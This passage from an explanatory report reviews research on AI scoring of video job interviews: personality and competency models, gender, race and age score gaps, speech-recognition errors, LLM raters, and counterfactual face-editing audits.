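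The models also separated the traits less well than the raters did. When the researchers applied the models from the first student sample to the second, the scores for extraversion and conscientiousness correlated 0.61, compared with 0.27 for the raters' scores. Both models gave higher scores to people who talked more. A group that gives longer answers would therefore score higher on both traits, and an auditor might mistake this single difference in answer length for two separate personality gaps. Hickman and colleagues still found the traits easier to tell apart in the models' scores than in human interviewers' scores from an earlier study.

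### Repeating the interview

Another 99 students answered the same questions twice, usually about 11 days apart. The researchers scored both interviews with the existing models. They also compared one model's score for the first interview with the second interview's score from a model trained on a different sample. This is a harder test, because a high correlation requires the person to behave consistently and the two models to measure the trait in a consistent way.

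| Trait | Self-report models, same model twice | Self-report models, different models | Observer models, same model twice | Observer models, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Agreeableness | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Emotional stability | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

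The self-report models of emotional stability gave the most repeatable scores, at 0.76, but on new samples those scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with the trait. The models were evidently measuring mostly some stable characteristic other than emotional stability. Repeatable scores are therefore weak evidence of validity. If that other characteristic is more common in one group, the score gap between groups will be just as repeatable.

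For extraversion and conscientiousness, observer models trained on different people, questions and raters gave fairly similar scores, and the features they shared made sense. All three extraversion models gave higher scores to people who talked more, louder and faster, and whose smiling varied more. All three conscientiousness models gave higher scores for longer answers and longer words, and lower scores for words such as "OK" and "yes".

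### Grades and test results

The students also reported their school and college grades and their scores on two US college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. These outcomes are useful because the raters did not supply them. Earlier research had linked conscientiousness to grades in particular.

| Outcome | Conscientiousness, questionnaire | Conscientiousness, observer models |
|---|---|---|
| College grades | 0.08 and 0.20 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
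| High school grades | 0.22 and 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| SAT verbal | −0.01 and 0.06 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| ACT | 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.22 |

The questionnaire has one correlation for each student sample, and the models have a range because two models from other samples scored each group.

Hickman and colleagues regard the links between the models' scores and academic outcomes as initial support for reading the scores as personality. In one of the student samples, adding the models' scores for the five traits to self-reports and observer ratings improved the prediction of high school grades and SAT maths results. But the five scores together explained at most 11% of the variance in any outcome, and they did not significantly predict college grades.

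The models' conscientiousness scores may also have partly measured verbal skill, since the models gave higher scores to long answers and long words. The questionnaire scores correlated more strongly with school grades than with verbal test results, as a measure of diligence should, while the models' scores correlated about equally with both. The raters' conscientiousness scores had a similar relationship with the SAT verbal test, so the models could have learned this from them. An employer may want articulate staff, but a gap between groups in such a score would be weak evidence of which group is more diligent.

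### The seven-month retest and the gender gap

In a larger study, *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), Koutsoumpis and colleagues asked 710 participants eight questions designed to bring out extraversion and conscientiousness. Their models, which used words, voice and facial expressions, explained an average of 32% of the variance in observer ratings of the two traits but only 12% in self-reports. These figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.57 and 0.35. The models predicted a trait better from answers to questions about that trait than from answers to the other questions.

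The scores were somewhat stable over seven months, but less reliable than personnel selection requires. In *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?*, Zhang, Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2024) trained a simpler model on transcripts alone, using 685 interviews of the same design. When 145 people repeated the interview, half of them within about seven months, their two scores correlated 0.58 for extraversion and 0.40 for conscientiousness, below the recommended minimum for selection of about 0.80. If scores follow normal curves, a correlation of 0.40 means that only about 27% of the people who scored in the top tenth the first time would do so again.

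Koutsoumpis and colleagues tested for bias by age, gender and attractiveness and found some. For example, the models often amplified gender differences in favour of women, as did the transcript model. In the next table, d is the women's average minus the men's. The impact ratio is for an employer who selects the top 10% from equal numbers of men and women with normally distributed scores.

| Source of the score | Extraversion, d | Impact ratio | Conscientiousness, d | Impact ratio |
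|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Observers | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Transcript model | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.29 |

The extraversion gap was three times as large in the observers' ratings as in the questionnaire, and larger still in the model's scores. On the questionnaire, women described themselves as considerably more conscientious than men did. The observers' ratings showed roughly the same gap, and most of the increase came from the model.

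The narrower spread of the model's scores could explain the model's part in both gaps. The model explained 36% of the variance in the observers' extraversion ratings and 23% in their conscientiousness ratings. The limit described earlier, the gap in the labels divided by the model's correlation with them, is therefore about 0.52 for extraversion and 1.00 for conscientiousness, and the model's gaps are below these limits. On the five-point scale, the extraversion gap shrank from about 0.26 points in the observers' ratings to 0.12 in the model's scores, but the differences between individuals shrank even more.

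Age was only weakly correlated with any of these scores (−0.07 to 0.07). Attractiveness, which raters judged separately from a few seconds of video, had a correlation of 0.25 with observers' extraversion ratings but only 0.12 with people's own. Its correlation with the extraversion scores from the transcript model, which had no visual input, was 0.13. For conscientiousness, using the transcript model did not reduce the correlation with attractiveness, perhaps because attractive people also gave answers that sounded more conscientious.

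### How questionnaires differ by gender, age and race

Questionnaire scores are a rough standard for judging a gap in video scores. If men and women describe themselves as equally extraverted in large samples, a big difference in a video system's extraversion scores needs an explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton in which women scored 0.84 standard deviations higher than men on emotionality and 0.37 higher on honesty-humility, but the difference in extraversion was only 0.08 and not significant. These traits come from the HEXACO model, an alternative to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility as a sixth trait and replaces neuroticism with emotionality, which partly overlaps with it.

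By this standard, the extraversion gap among the observers is harder to accept as a real difference than the conscientiousness gap. But the standard varies from sample to sample. For *AVI-Personality*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 646 mock interviews with equal numbers of men and women in the United States, and their questionnaires showed practically no gender difference in conscientiousness. At least three trained raters judged each person. The table shows the share of the variance in each trait that gender and age accounted for, after controlling for education, ethnicity and each other. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

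| Trait | Gender, questionnaire | Gender, observers | Age, questionnaire | Age, observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 1.3%* | 2.9%* | 9.4%* | 1.2%* |
| Emotionality | 13.2%* | 17.7%* | 2.9%* | 3.4%* |
| Extraversion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.8%* | 0.8% |
| Agreeableness | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.9%* | 0.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.1% | 1.5%* | 2.4%* | 1.5%* |
| Openness | 1.8%* | 5.7%* | 1.8%* | 0.7% |

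These figures show how large a difference is, but not which group scored higher. For two groups of equal size, 1.5% of the variance corresponds to a gap of about 0.25 standard deviations. The observers therefore saw a modest gender difference in conscientiousness that the participants did not report, and a larger one in openness. Neither column shows the extraversion gap from the 2024 study.

The discrepancy runs the other way for age. All six questionnaire scores varied with age, honesty-humility the most, but the observers' ratings of honesty-humility showed little of that difference. A model that reproduced their ratings would therefore show almost no age gap in honesty-humility. An auditor would probably welcome that result. The questionnaires suggest that the ratings may have missed a real difference, although older people may simply rate their own honesty more highly.

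For race, the main reference is a meta-analysis by Foldes, Duehr and Ones (2008), *Group Differences in Personality*. It combined more than 700 measured differences between five US racial groups, including Asian Americans and American Indians, whom earlier research had often left out. The data came from 44 personality assessments, according to the paper's summary. The patterns of racial differences differed between the broad Big Five traits and their facets, which are narrower components such as sociability within extraversion. A video score labelled "extraversion" that mostly reflects loudness and talking time is closer to one facet than to the whole trait, so its racial gaps should be compared with gaps in that facet.

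In the 2026 interviews, ethnicity had no significant effect on any questionnaire score. Among the observer ratings, it had a significant effect only on openness, where it explained 1.9% of the variance. The study had only 73 Black and 30 Asian participants, so it could easily have missed differences large enough to matter in hiring. As calculated earlier, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations is enough to fail the four-fifths rule when an employer selects the top 10%.

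### What agreement between observers can't settle

Psychologists who develop tests don't treat a difference between group averages as proof of bias. Hickman and colleagues point out that equal outcomes are rejected as the definition of fairness by both main sets of professional guidelines in the United States, the *Standards* and the *Principles* of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). They also apply this point to vendors, because those who promote their products as unbiased usually publish little more than comparisons of averages. On this view, a vendor has to show that the score means the same thing for every group.

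The argument is sound, but it needs a measure of the trait that is free of the suspected bias, and observer ratings are unlikely to meet that requirement. Observers of the ChaLearn clips favoured some groups after watching 15 seconds of video. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have carried over so well between samples partly because raters share stereotypes based on physical appearance. Shared stereotypes could explain the high correlations for extraversion as well as accurate measurement could. The study did not test for group bias, as SIOP notes in its summary for employers.

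A similar problem affects the evidence that observer ratings predict how recruiters judge an applicant. In the 2026 study, trait ratings based on the personality questions explained between 18% and 27% of the variance in recruiters' ratings of job skills and interview performance, while questionnaires explained between 3% and 11%. *AVI-Personality* treats this as support for the observer ratings, but the recruiters had watched the same people answer the same questions. If a confident manner or a pleasant face impressed both sets of raters, their ratings would agree whether or not the impression was right.

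Agreement between observers and the person being rated is stronger evidence, because the two rely on different information. For conscientiousness, it reached 0.41 in the 2026 study, compared with 0.04 and 0.15 in the two student samples that Hickman and colleagues collected. Agreement on extraversion, at 0.42, was about the same as in the first student sample, and agreement on agreeableness was lower than in either. Longer training for the raters may have helped with conscientiousness. But the interview question about that trait asked how typical it was for the participant's work or workspace to be disorganized, so anyone who answered honestly told the raters part of what the questionnaire asked. Applicants for a real job have much more reason to hide disorganization than participants in a mock interview do.

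Some of the agreement can also come from group membership alone. Self-reports and observer ratings of emotionality correlated 0.37, and gender accounted for 13% of the variance in one and 18% in the other. If women scored higher on both, as they usually do, gender alone would produce a correlation of about 0.15. Among people of the same gender, the correlation would be about 0.26, so an employer comparing two women would have a less accurate score than the 0.37 implies. For the other traits, the gender differences are too small to affect the correlation much.

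Questionnaires aren't conclusive either. People compare themselves with those around them, and they may share observers' beliefs about their group. If a gap appears in both questionnaires and observers' ratings, as it did for conscientiousness in 2024, it is more likely to reflect a real difference, though this isn't proof. There is more reason to doubt observers' ratings when the gap appears only there.

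### Personality and job performance

Even a perfect personality score would have limited value to an employer. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-examined decades of research on hiring methods and concluded that they remain useful but predict job performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Employers have performance data only for the people they hired, whose scores usually vary less than those of all applicants. This narrower range lowers the measured correlation between scores and performance, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues found that many earlier studies had adjusted it too much. The revised correlation between conscientiousness and job performance is about 0.2.

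Most of the evidence behind such figures comes from people who already had the job when they took the test, according to *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection* (Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm, 2022). These employees had less reason than applicants to present themselves as tidy and hard-working.

A video score adds further error. Suppose observer-rated conscientiousness correlates 0.2 with performance, and a model's scores correlate 0.44 with the ratings, as they did on new samples in the study by Hickman and colleagues. If the model captures nothing else that matters at work, its scores would correlate about 0.09 (0.2 × 0.44) with performance. An employer who picked the top 10% of scorers would get people who perform about 0.15 standard deviations better than average. If the scores also had the transcript model's gender gap, men would be selected at 29%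 of the rate for women.

The real figure could be higher, because the score may pick up verbal skill or other useful qualities, or lower, because real applicants prepare their answers. None of these studies measured the participants' job performance, and the first evidence on careers came later, from a commercial tool. Hickman and colleagues say employers need evidence on outcomes such as performance and staff turnover before using such scores to select people. They warn that without it the tools will be open to legal challenge.

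## 2021 to 2026: scoring the transcript instead of the face

After HireVue dropped facial analysis in 2021, it scored mainly what applicants said. A model that receives only a transcript can't be affected by a headscarf, a dark picture or a bookshelf. It also doesn't receive vocal pitch, which revealed gender almost perfectly in the mock interviews that Booth and colleagues studied. But people's words also differ by gender, age and background, and the software has to recognise those words correctly before it can score them.

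### How a transcript scorer works

Speech-recognition software first turns the recording into text. The older scoring method, described earlier, trains a model to predict human ratings from verbal features. The simplest features are a "bag of words", which records whether the applicant used each word on a long list. It ignores context, so "hard" counts the same in "a hard surface" and "a hard exam". A language model can instead turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that also reflects the context.

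The newer method is to give a large language model, such as GPT-4, the whole transcript and written instructions, and ask it for a rating. The model needs no training on interviews, so almost any employer can do this.

| Possible cause of a score gap | Can it affect a transcript-only score? |
|---|---|
| Skin colour, face, clothing, lighting, room | Not directly, because the model gets no picture |
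| Pitch and loudness | Not directly, because the model gets no sound |
| Recognition errors | Yes, if the software mishears some accents more often |
| Dialect and word choice | Yes, if the model prefers one group's way of speaking |
| Topics | Yes, since maternity leave or 30 years of experience reveals gender or age |
| Raters' prejudices | Yes, if the model learned from their ratings |

Raters usually watch the video even when the model doesn't receive it, so their reactions to people's looks can still influence which words the model scores highly.

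### HireVue's competency scores

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, describes a commercial scorer of the older type. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, and the fifth was at Utah State University. The system scores 15 competencies, which are clusters of knowledge, skills and habits that matter at work, rather than the Big Five personality traits. Dependability resembles conscientiousness, but problem solving, for example, is not a personality trait.

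Thirty trained raters watched about 30,000 answers from real job applicants and scored them on scales that described specific behaviours. At least two raters scored each answer. The model received only a bag of words and 768 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. HireVue's researchers left out the voice and face partly because earlier studies had found wider group differences with non-verbal features and more errors on darker skin.

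The final step was a regression that gave each number a weight. In outline, training minimised

prediction error + λ × size of the weights + β × score gaps between groups.

The λ term limits overfitting, and the β term penalises score gaps by gender, race and age. Two psychologists chose β, accepting slightly lower accuracy to get smaller gaps. As with adversarial training, the system can score an applicant without data on their group.

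| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.66 on average (0.55 to 0.74) |
| Correlation between scores when applicants interviewed again, about 44 days later | 0.72 |
| Correlation between scores for different competencies | 0.58 |
| Correlation with job outcomes | 0.24 (0.20 to 0.27) |
| Standardized gaps in the training sample | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| Standardized gaps at four employers | −0.20 to 0.10 |

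A negative gap means that a group scored lower than the comparison group, which was men, white people or people under 40.

The agreement with human ratings is high, considering that the ratings had a reliability of about 0.66. Even a perfect model of the raters' shared judgement would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.81 (the square root of 0.66). The overlap between competencies is less encouraging. The communication score correlated 0.74 with the others, so much of what the system measures is probably a general ability to speak well in an interview. A gap between groups in that ability would appear in most of the 15 scores.

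The evidence on job outcomes is stronger than that for the research models of personality. It covers 1,124 people at five organisations, four of them call centres, and the outcomes included sales, customer satisfaction and supervisors' ratings. The scores had a correlation of 0.24 with job outcomes, so an employer who picked the top-scoring 10% would get people who perform about 0.42 standard deviations better than average. The earlier estimate for a video-based conscientiousness score was 0.15. In earlier research, structured interviews scored by people have a comparable correlation of 0.32. However, Liff and colleagues had no human ratings of the same applicants.

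HireVue's researchers call the gaps minimal, and in 12 of the 14 comparisons at employers the confidence interval included zero. But if an employer selects the top 10% from two equal-sized groups with normally distributed scores, a gap of 0.14 gives an impact ratio of about 0.78 and a gap of 0.20 gives about 0.70, both of which fail the four-fifths rule. The study's average gap is close to zero, but this is less informative because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

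The employers' data are the better test, because the developers tuned the penalty on the training sample. They also had to use software to guess the gender, age and race of people in that sample from video thumbnails. The software was right 99% of the time for gender, 91% for age and 87% for race. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and make gaps look smaller. With two equal groups and 13% of people in the wrong one, a true gap of 0.19 would appear as 0.14. The employers' data contain no comparison by age, so the only evidence on older applicants comes from guessed ages.

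Small gaps do not rule out bias here, because the penalty shrinks any difference between groups, whether it comes from the raters' prejudice or a real difference in the competency.

### When the software mishears

Researchers measure transcription accuracy with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In a 2020 study of five commercial systems, the rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of Black speakers' samples, compared with fewer than 2% of white speakers' (Stanford, 2020). The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the systems had trouble with the sound of the speech and not just with unfamiliar grammar or vocabulary.

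Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major speech recognition systems still make far more errors for Black speakers, and that some companies use AI to transcribe and analyse interview answers. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of medical transcription, reports that commercial systems misheard or invented filler words, disproportionately for Black speakers. Such small words can affect a score, since the conscientiousness models described earlier marked people down for saying "OK" and "yes".

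In *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025) studied how much these transcription errors matter in hiring, using two samples of 1,014 and 414 mock video interviews. They obtained one human transcript and four automatic ones for the interviews, then trained and tested scoring models on each type. They compared men with women, white people with people of colour (and with Black people separately), and native English speakers with people who had learned English as a second language.

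The commercial transcription services showed significant bias in nearly all of these comparisons, but their errors didn't change the gaps in interview scores between groups much or make the scores noticeably less accurate for one group than another. A likely reason is that a score draws on hundreds of words, so scattered mistakes partly cancel out.

This is good evidence about averages, but a small average effect can hide a large one for a few people. Suppose that a garbled transcript costs an applicant 0.5 standard deviations, and that this happens to 20% of Black applicants and 2% of white applicants. The gap between the groups grows by

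0.5 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.09 standard deviations.

An average applicant with a garbled transcript would fall from the middle of the ranking to about the 31st percentile, and an auditor could easily miss the drop.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as raters

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, general-purpose language models that are now long out of date, on the 685 mock interviews discussed in the previous section. The prompt told the model to act as a psychologist, included the eight questions and answers, named the trait each question targeted, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 with reasons. Neither model had been trained on the study's ratings, unlike the simpler transcript model the researchers used for comparison.

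| Source of the score | Extraversion: variance in observer ratings explained | Extraversion: d, women minus men | Conscientiousness: variance in observer ratings explained | Conscientiousness: d, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.37 | 8% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 0.31 | 11% | 0.40 |
| Trained transcript model | 36% | 0.44 | 23% | 0.68 |
| Observers | – | 0.31 | – | 0.48 |

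GPT-4 predicted the observers' extraversion ratings better than the trained model did, but it was worse at conscientiousness. GPT-4 explained about 40% of the variance in conscientiousness when the researchers named the narrower facet behind each question in the prompt, such as diligence or organization, and asked for a rating of each facet. Without this guidance, it explained practically none.

Both GPT models scored women higher than men on both traits, although by less than the trained model did. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gaps to the language models' much larger training data. Random variation in the GPT scores is another likely cause. When GPT-4 rated the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated 0.79 for extraversion and 0.61 for conscientiousness. If the scores are normally distributed, only about 40% of the applicants in the top tenth for conscientiousness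 would stay there on a second run.

This randomness spreads the scores out without changing the difference between men's and women's averages, so it lowers d. If two runs correlate at r, averaging many runs would raise the gap to about

d / √r.

Corrected for inconsistency between runs, the gap in GPT-4's conscientiousness scores is 0.40 / √0.61 = 0.51, slightly more than the gap in the observers' ratings. An employer who averaged several runs to get more dependable scores would also widen the gap.

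Looks had less influence on the scores when the model worked from text and was not trained on the observers' ratings. Attractiveness correlated 0.15 with the observers' conscientiousness ratings and 0.16 with the scores of the model trained on them, but only 0.07 with GPT-4's scores. Age had almost no correlation with the GPT models' scores. However, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ji and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 was more likely to rate men and older people low on openness when it judged personality from text.

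The GPT models were poor at choosing whom to hire because they gave so many people similar, high interview scores. When picking fewer than ten people, they matched professional recruiters on less than 10% of their choices. Agreement passed 50% only when more than 200 of the 685 people were picked, and picking 200 at random would already give 29%. The recruiters' own ratings were only moderately reliable (0.56), which explains some of the disagreement. But GPT-4's interview scores correlated at 0.85 when people took the interview again months later, so it was consistently measuring something other than what the recruiters valued.

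*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and models from Meta and DeepSeek, on transcripts of real interviews. Their Big Five ratings were consistent but still agreed poorly with the speakers' own questionnaire scores.

### British and Indian transcripts

In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between two groups of job seekers. They recorded 100 people in the UK and Ireland and 100 students at an Indian university answering general interview questions in English. Technical problems left 95 transcripts from the UK and Ireland and 99 from India. The researchers replaced names, cities and employers with placeholders, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 to rate each transcript for hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

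| Quality, scored from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o | Indian median | British median |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Positive impression | 2.50 | 3.33 |
| Self-promotion | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| Storytelling | 2.00 | 3.00 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Gemini also rated the Indian transcripts lower, except on self-promotion, where the difference was not significant. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen British transcript would outscore a randomly chosen Indian one for hireability about 76% of the time with GPT-4o and 80% with Gemini, counting each tie as half a win. If scores were normally distributed, 76% would correspond to a gap of about one standard deviation.

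Rao and colleagues link the gap to features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. But when they adjusted for these, along with reading ease and words that express doubt or confidence, the British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability. That is close to the original half-point difference between the medians, so the measured features explain little of the gap.

The two groups differed in more than culture. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half the British group were 30 or older and many had probably worked for longer. Everyone in the British group spoke English as a first language. The speech-recognition software may have made more mistakes with Indian accents, although a manual check of 30% of the transcripts found that most errors involved names, which the researchers had removed. More importantly, no human raters scored the answers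 independently, and the study didn't compare people with similar experience, so it can't show how much of the gap is measurement bias.

The researchers then tested whether names affected the scores. They made eight copies of each of 50 Indian transcripts, changing only the name to suggest a man or a woman, northern or southern India, and a higher or lower caste. GPT-4o's scores did not differ significantly by caste or region. Gender had small effects on hireability and positive impression, but these disappeared in follow-up comparisons.

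This is stronger evidence than the comparison between countries, because only the name changed. But all the names were Indian, so the experiment can't show whether an Indian name lowers an applicant's score compared with a British one. The original gap appeared in transcripts without names, so an employer could not have removed it by hiding names.

### Newer models and a return to video

By 2026, researchers were giving language models examples of earlier ratings. *Cross-Protocol Personality Assessment with LLMs* (Shan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns each video into a transcript with written descriptions of the voice and visible behaviour. The system then searches a library of people who answered different questions and whom human observers have already rated. It finds a group whose behaviour is similar to the applicant's and picks the closest match, then others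 from that group whose personality ratings differ as much as possible. Three language models use these examples to rate the applicant, and the system averages their scores.

The researchers tested the method in both directions between two sets of interviews, with 644 and 677 people. Average squared error was 44% lower in one direction and 17% lower in the other than with the best method that used no examples. Some of this improvement may come from correcting models that score everyone too high, which would not change how applicants rank. Score gaps could also return through the observers' judgements in the examples, including any prejudice, and through the information from the face and voice in the written descriptions.

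Zhang and colleagues tested several kinds of model on the 646 interviews in the *AVI-Personality* dataset. Models that combined text, voice and video did best, but their lead over text-only models was modest, so voice and video may add little for interviews like these.

Other models now take the video itself as input. Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Prejudice*, tested 27 of them on 1,104 of the ChaLearn clips. Each model rated the speaker's Big Five traits on five levels, explained its ratings, and answered multiple-choice questions about what happened in the clip. Across all the models, 51% of the correct ratings were for clips where the model failed the questions about behaviour. For the best commercial models, the figure was about 15%. No model got the rating, explanation and questions all right in more than 33.5% of the clips.

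Models often reach the right score without identifying the behaviour that should support it, which Kang and colleagues call a "Prejudice Gap". A score counts as right if it agrees with the ChaLearn labels, so a model could do better by recognising a speaker's gender or race, but the test doesn't show that any model did so. Some questions are about exactly when a fleeting expression occurs or where in the picture a movement happens, and a fair human judge might get those wrong too.

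## 2025: changing the apparent gender, race or age of the person in the video

One way to test whether a model reacts to gender, race or age is to alter a video so that the same person appears to belong to another group, and then score it again. This is more direct than comparing men's and women's scores, since a gap between them doesn't prove that the model reacts to gender. In *Behind the Screens*, Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2025) used such altered copies, which they call counterfactual videos, to test a model that predicts the Big Five and an interview score.

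Earlier work on photographs had shown that comparisons between different people can mislead. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) studied software that guesses gender from a face. On a collection of portraits of members of parliament, it made the most mistakes with dark-skinned women. But hardly any light-skinned women in the collection had short hair, so the effects of skin colour and hair length were hard to separate. When the researchers generated matched faces that differed in chosen attributes, the errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, and skin colour was not among the main causes.

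### Counterfactual fairness

The standard behind the audit is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) defined in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A model meets it if, for every person and every possible score y,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ is the model's score, A is the person's group, and X is everything else we can observe about them. The left side is the probability that a person from group a gets the score y. The right side is the probability that the same person would get y if they had belonged to group a′ instead. So the score must not depend on which group the person was born into or appears to belong to.

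In the original definition, the condition after the bar is the same on both sides because both sides describe the same person. Mujtaba and Mahapatra print A = a′ on the right, which would describe a comparison with a different person who belongs to the other group. Their experiment still follows the original definition on this point, because it scores the same people twice.

In another respect, the test is narrower than the definition of Kusner and colleagues, under which changing a person's group also changes everything the group has caused in their life. Suppose employers give men more chances to lead projects, so women have fewer leadership stories to tell in an interview. A model that rewards such stories would score a woman lower than if she had been a man, because as a man she would have had more of them to tell. Editing her face doesn't change her answers, so the test would not detect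 this difference.

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how useful the full definition is. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an auditor must first choose which imaginary world to compare with the real one. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that meets the definition also gives each group the same distribution of predictions. If so, the definition would rule out a score gap even where the groups differ in the trait. A later paper rejects this in its title, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Editing only the face avoids the problem, because a model can pass that test and still have a score gap that comes from something other than the face.

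### How the edit works

Mujtaba and Mahapatra trained the model themselves on the ChaLearn clips, 15-second videos labelled with strangers' first impressions. The full version uses the face, the background scene, the voice and the transcript. They also trained versions with a single kind of input, including one that uses only the face.

To change a face, they used StyleGAN2, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture of a face. The list is called a latent code, and similar codes give similar faces. The procedure has six steps:

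1. Split the clip into frames and centre the face in each.
2. Find the latent code from which the generator produces the closest match to the frame. This is called inversion.
3. Shift the code in the direction of another gender, race or age.
4. Generate a new face from the shifted code, and apply a second shift that removes visual flaws.
5. Put the new frames through the scoring model and compare the result with the score for frames that went through steps 1 and 2 and were rebuilt without a change of group.
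6. Check with a separate classifier whether the person now appears to belong to the other group.

The third step is simple arithmetic:

new code = z + λα,

where z is the original code, α is the direction of the change and λ is its size. The method of finding α comes from Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. They generated 500,000 faces, had software sort them by an attribute such as gender, and found the flat boundary that best separated the codes of male faces from those of female ones. The direction α runs straight across that boundary. A small λ gives a slightly more feminine face, while a very large one gives a face that no longer looks like the same person.

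Mujtaba and Mahapatra used existing directions for gender and age and computed their own for race. They had to drop clips in which the speaker wasn't facing the camera, leaving 6,680 of the 10,000. African-American speakers appear in 842 of the remaining clips. Only 226 show people aged 40 or over, all of them white, because the age labels cover only white speakers.

### The gaps before editing

Men, African-American speakers and people aged 40 or over had lower average scores for extraversion, openness and the interview in the unedited videos. The interview gaps can be converted to the standardized scale using the published averages and standard deviations.

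| Source of the interview score | d, women minus men | d, white minus African-American | d, under 40 minus 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Full model | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Face only | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Voice only | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The racial gap widened from 0.28 in the labels to 0.43 in the full model's predictions. More than half of the increase comes from the narrower spread of the predictions, as described earlier for the student interviews. The rest comes from a slightly larger difference in points, 0.048 compared with 0.041 in the labels.

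The racial gap is more than three times as large with the face alone as with the voice alone, which suggests that the full model's racial gap comes mostly from the picture. The gender gap is widest with the voice alone. An experiment that edits only faces is therefore better suited to finding the source of the racial gap than the source of the gender gap.

The version trained only on transcripts had no gap only because it gave almost everyone the same score. Every group averaged 0.507, with a standard deviation of 0.005. This version's published accuracy of 0.880 for the interview score is about what a developer would get by predicting the average for every clip. The lack of a gap is therefore not evidence that transcripts are fairer.

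### How the scores moved

The researchers edited the videos so that men looked like women, African-American speakers looked white or Asian, and older people looked younger. Each edit made people in a lower-scoring group look more like those in a higher-scoring one. The next table shows the main changes they describe for the face-only model.

| Edit | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
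| Men to women | Interview, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism | None reported |
| African-American to white or Asian | Interview, openness and extraversion (slightly), neuroticism | None reported |
| 40 or over to younger | Interview, openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness |

The edited men's median for extraversion reached the women's and in some cases slightly passed it.

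Not every change would help a candidate. Older people's conscientiousness scores fell somewhat when they were made to look younger, which agrees with HireVue's finding that ChaLearn's workers rated older people as more conscientious. Mujtaba and Mahapatra also count the rise in neuroticism as a possible harm. That rise may instead help the candidate, because a high score on this ChaLearn label means emotional stability, even though researchers often call the label neuroticism. Women and white speakers had higher labels on average, so if the model kept the label's direction, a rise after editing would be expected and would count in the candidate's favour.

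To see how the edits would affect hiring, the researchers selected the 200 clips with the highest interview scores. They always divided the lower-scoring group's selection rate by the other group's, so their ratio can exceed 1. The clip counts in the table are calculated from the published ratios and group sizes. The edited people compete against unedited members of the other group.

| Group edited | Clips expected at equal rates | Face only, before | Face only, after | Full model, before | Full model, after |
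|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 83 | 34 (ratio 0.29) | 140 (3.31) | 47 (0.44) | 112 (1.80) |
| African-American | 25 | 8 (0.29) | 27 (1.08) | 11 (0.40) | 12 (0.44) |
| 40 or over | 8 | 0 (0.00) | 5 (0.61) | 9 (1.12) | 3 (0.36) |

Mujtaba and Mahapatra's before-and-after summary covers only the face-only model, where all three groups gained places. In the full model, the edit more than doubled the number of men but added only one clip of an African-American speaker. Older people edited to look younger lost six of their nine places. The full model still received the speakers' original voices and words, which probably limited the effect of the new faces. The edit also created combinations, such as a woman's face with a man's voice, that hardly ever occur in the training clips, and a model's response to such input is hard to predict.

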